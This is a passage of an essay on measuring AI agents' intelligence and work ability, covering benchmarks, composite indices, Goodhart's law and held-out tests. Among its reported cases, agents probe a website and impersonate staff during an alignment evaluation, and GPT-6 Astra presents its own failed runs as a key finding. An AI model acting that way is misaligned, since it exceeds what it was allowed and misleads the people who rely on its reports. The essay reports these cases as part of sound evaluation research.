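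"Human level" depends on the people tested and on the difficulty of the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire, a card-based video game, at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt described the same model as effectively at human parity on ARC-AGI-3 in a statement that accompanied OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but he limited the claim to that benchmark.

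Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a broader standard, that an AI should be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. He considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, but says it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His standard is sensible for office work, but because it requires only "most" tasks, an AI could meet it while failing completely at four tasks in ten. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting a narrower result, such as that the agent scored higher than 60% of the people tested, who had the same number of trials.

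### Will it do the job?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. The work was graded by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, despite their near tie on the index. None of the six models met the standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level.

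The study continued a series that began in October with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model in that first round had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

The percentages are the share of requirements that a model's work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading 65% as 65% of the way to automation. The requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on text in a pilot experiment that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have rejected that report no matter how many other requirements it met.

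An average also doesn't show how many tasks an employer could hand over. A model that did 9 of 11 tasks perfectly and failed the other two completely would average 82%, the same as one that fell slightly short on all 11. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, avoids this by counting only complete successes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder reported that the best rate rose to 16.1% with the release of Fable 5, from 2.5% eight months earlier.

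The 17-point gap might suggest that the index is a bad predictor of performance at work, but one pair of models can't show this. Suppose that scores for work have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and a correlation of 0.8 with the index, which would be very good predictive validity. Among models with the same index score, the standard deviation of their work scores would still be

20·√(1 − 0.8²) = 12 points

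and that of the difference between two such models would be 12·√2, or about 17 points. So a gap of this size is quite ordinary even for a good index. It does show that the index can't settle a choice between two leading models, which is what many buyers want to use it for.

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65% on Epoch AI's work in October, although Astra had led on the index by 166 to 164. The software engineering part of the index put Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164, so it would have been a better guide for an employer who needed a programmer.

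Epoch AI's study used only 11 tasks. If the differences between two models' scores on each task have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference is about 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 is only just over twice that. The tasks also come from one research organisation, whose staff set the standard. The models got no feedback they could learn from, so the study tests skill in an unfamiliar workplace more than adaptation to it.

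A different selection of work puts a different model first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, although they found it bad at software engineering. They excluded industries such as government and real estate, where they expect frontier models to matter less. A score therefore has predictive validity for a particular kind of work, and establishing that validity requires testing many models of the same generation on that work.

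### Is it dangerous?

How dangerous an agent is depends on what it tries to do and what it has access to, and a composite of speed, quality and generalisation measures neither. Epoch AI reports in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that agents probed its website and impersonated staff during an outside alignment evaluation in October 2026. No learning curve would have predicted this behaviour.

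A low score isn't evidence of safety either. A lookup table that controls a weapon can kill people without adapting. Safeguards can also lower a score while the underlying model stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on a programming test after Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier. The classifier sends the requests it blocks, including some harmless ones, to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new score describes what customers get, but someone who stole the model could run it without the classifier and would get its original ability.

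A high score is a reason for caution, because an agent that adapts quickly may change its behaviour after its safety tests. Those tests probably need repeating more often.

### Money, tools and charisma

Any measure based on success has to account for agents that succeed because of what they own. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* raises this problem with Legg and Hutter's informal definition. A billion dollars would help someone achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but it wouldn't make them more intelligent.

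A commenter on the post replies that money is part of the environment. Universal intelligence tests every agent in the same environments, so no agent can bring its own money. The post's author answers that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person. The commenter responds that the formal measure evaluates algorithms, which have no physical strength of their own. The same response applies to Gamez's rock.

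That seems right about the formula, but real tests don't compare bare algorithms. An AI agent includes its harness, so a search engine or a calculator could count as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings. The simplest solution is to test every agent with and without the tool. If agent F scores 0.8 with a search engine and 0.5 without, while G scores 0.7 either way, F outscores G only with the tool. Using a tool well can take intelligence, so the score with the tool is still worth reporting.

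*What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. This would also stop an agent from counting as intelligent just because it has more resources, but like Goertzel's efficient measure, it can reward low resource use far too much. Comparing what agents achieve on the same budget, say $10 per task and then $100, avoids that problem.

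### Can more intelligence hurt?

If intelligence is defined as success across environments, more of it can never reduce overall success. Many people would prefer to leave open whether it can. Imagine that people trade only with partners too simple to cheat them, so a simple agent scores 0.8 and a cunning one scores 0.3. If most environments in the measure are like this, the simple agent counts as more intelligent, even if the cunning one is better at learning and planning. It seems more natural to say that the cunning agent's intelligence harmed it.

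Under this definition, a more intelligent agent can still do worse in any given environment. Whether more memory or computing power raises the total score is a factual question that the definition doesn't settle. If extra memory lowered the score, the definition would imply that the memory had made the agent less intelligent, which would be odd but not contradictory.

For measurement, it seems better to keep defining intelligence by outcome than to define it by processes such as planning and abstraction. A definition by process would let us test whether those processes help, which would tell us more about how intelligent agents work. But someone would have to recognise the same processes in a rat and a computer program, and a table that lists an action for each history can produce the same behaviour as planning. With a definition by outcome, high reward on the test can't be evidence that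 adaptation is useful, because the score consists of reward. That evidence has to come from outside the test. For example, a dishwashing robot that learns to work faster by breaking plates will score very well if the reward counts only speed.

### What happens when developers aim for the score

Once a score is public, developers have a reason to raise it in ways that don't improve what it measures. This is an example of Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure gets worse when people make it their target.

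Suppose a score is the sum of an agent's general ability to adapt and a bonus from preparation for that particular test, and that the two are independent. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across agents and the bonus has one of 2, the correlation between score and ability is

10 / √(10² + 2²) = 0.98

If developers start to compete and the standard deviation of the bonus rises to 10, the correlation falls to 0.71. If ability and the bonus both follow a bell curve, then for an agent that scores 20 points above average, the part of that lead that ability accounts for falls from about 19 points to 10, on average.

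A model's score can reflect answers it remembers from training, even when nobody has cheated. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the security company removed 63 of the model's solutions from its results because the model had recalled the published fix from training. ARC Prize has found signs that models are similarly familiar with its older puzzles.

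Held-out environments are the most direct safeguard. Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, tested five models on GDPval, a public benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations, and on its own held-out extension of the benchmark.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
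| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder held-out tasks could explain the drops, but they would not easily explain why Fable 5 moves from last place to first. The order of the other four means less, because their public scores are within 1.5 points of each other. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate.

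A held-out set loses value each time a developer gets a score from it. If ten versions of an agent are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the average. An evaluator can limit the number of attempts or retest the highest-scoring version on unused environments.

A new test set helps when a model already knows the old one. Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, so Epoch AI's researchers also used its 2026 sequel, which models know less about. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest difficulty, twice its rate in the original. Mantell and Stewart caution that this setting is easier than the original's, and top human players also do better on it, winning about 95%. The result is reasonable evidence that Astra's skill didn't come solely from knowledge of the old game, but the two percentages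 aren't comparable. Giving the same people both tests is a good way to see how much harder one is than the other.

Disclosing the harness and the cost lets readers see what a score required, though people can still optimise for the score. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model's leading score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Endor Labs measured a median of only 1.9 minutes on its coding tasks, so the time or cost on one test is a poor guide to the time or cost on another.

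The version of the index matters too. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that comparisons were using an outdated version of an index, on which Fable 5.1 led 66 to 61, while the two models tied at 53 on the current version. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October and judged one sound and three flawed, but couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because they provided too little information.

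### A specimen report

A report on agent B could fit on one page. The number of runs, the cost and the harness details are also invented, and the rest follows from B's learning curves.

| Item | Report for agent B |
|---|---|
| Composite score | 0.53 |
| Environments and weights | Environments 1, 2 and 3, one-third each, chosen before testing |
| Merging rule | Arithmetic mean of average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
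| Clock and horizon | Trials, 200 per environment |
| Harness | Memory kept between trials, no outside tools |
| Prior exposure | None known, and 0.10 in every environment with memory erased |
| Speed (threshold 0.6) | 44 trials, 44 trials, never |
| First-trial performance | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Performance after 200 trials | 0.93, 0.93, 0.10 |
| Average reward | 0.74, 0.74, 0.10 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.32 between environment 1 and the average of the other two |
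| Retention | Not tested |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 0.50–0.55 for these environments, from 20 runs in each |
| Uncertainty elsewhere | Too large to be useful with three environments |
| Cost | $300 for one run through all three environments |

A reader who sees only the first row would choose A, which scores 0.67. The rows for speed and average reward show that B's low score comes entirely from the third environment. B is the better choice for someone whose work resembles the first two, provided the agent will stay in each environment for more than about 134 trials.
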